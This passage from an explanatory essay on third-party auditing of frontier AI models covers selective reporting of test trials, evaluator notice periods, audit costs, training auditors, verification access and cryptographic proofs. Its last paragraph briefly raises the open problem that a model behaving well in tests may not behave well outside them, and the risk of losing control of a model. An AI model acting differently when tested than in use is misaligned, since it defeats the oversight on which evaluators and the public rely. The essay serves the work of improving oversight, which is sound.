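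Tests may change from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how a hurried developer might plan ten trials of a test, have technical problems with some of them and report only five. If a fault appears in one in five trials on average, ten trials will miss it 11% of the time and five will miss it 33% of the time. The post recommends that third parties run standard tests for every release. This would make results easier to compare, though it would not show whether the tests measure the right thing.

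### What money can and cannot solve

Developers could give evaluators more time almost immediately, since nothing new would have to be invented. Evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators need a legal mandate. A law could guarantee 20 business days, though developers would object to the delay.

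Money is not the main obstacle either. At $1 million each, 24 AAL-2 audits a year would cost $24 million, about a quarter of what the 0.1% levy in the earlier example would raise. More money could also pay for repeat tests, secure offices and legal protection for auditors.

Finding enough auditors will take longer. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting people for particular specialities and training university researchers, who often have the technical skills and could work on audits part-time. Experts in accounting, biology and computer security could work together under one lead auditor. But some new auditors will want jobs at AI companies later, so training will not remove the conflict of interest that comes with a small field.

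More access would settle many factual disputes. With the original test records and the right to repeat the tests, an auditor can find out whether a developer reported only its best results. Proving that the developer has no undisclosed model is much harder. Engineers are working on ways to account for all of a company's computing power, and on cryptographic proofs that could confirm a fact about a model without revealing its design. These methods still need research before they are practical for frontier models. In one trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, secure hardware let both sides keep their information private, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

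The hardest questions need new science, because researchers do not yet know how to tell whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave well outside it, or how to estimate the risk of losing control of a model from evidence about its behaviour. Even an auditor with unlimited access and a generous budget could not find that estimate in a company's files, because the company does not know it either. For now, the auditor can give an opinion on the narrower claims it has checked, decline to give one on the overall risk, and explain what evidence is missing.
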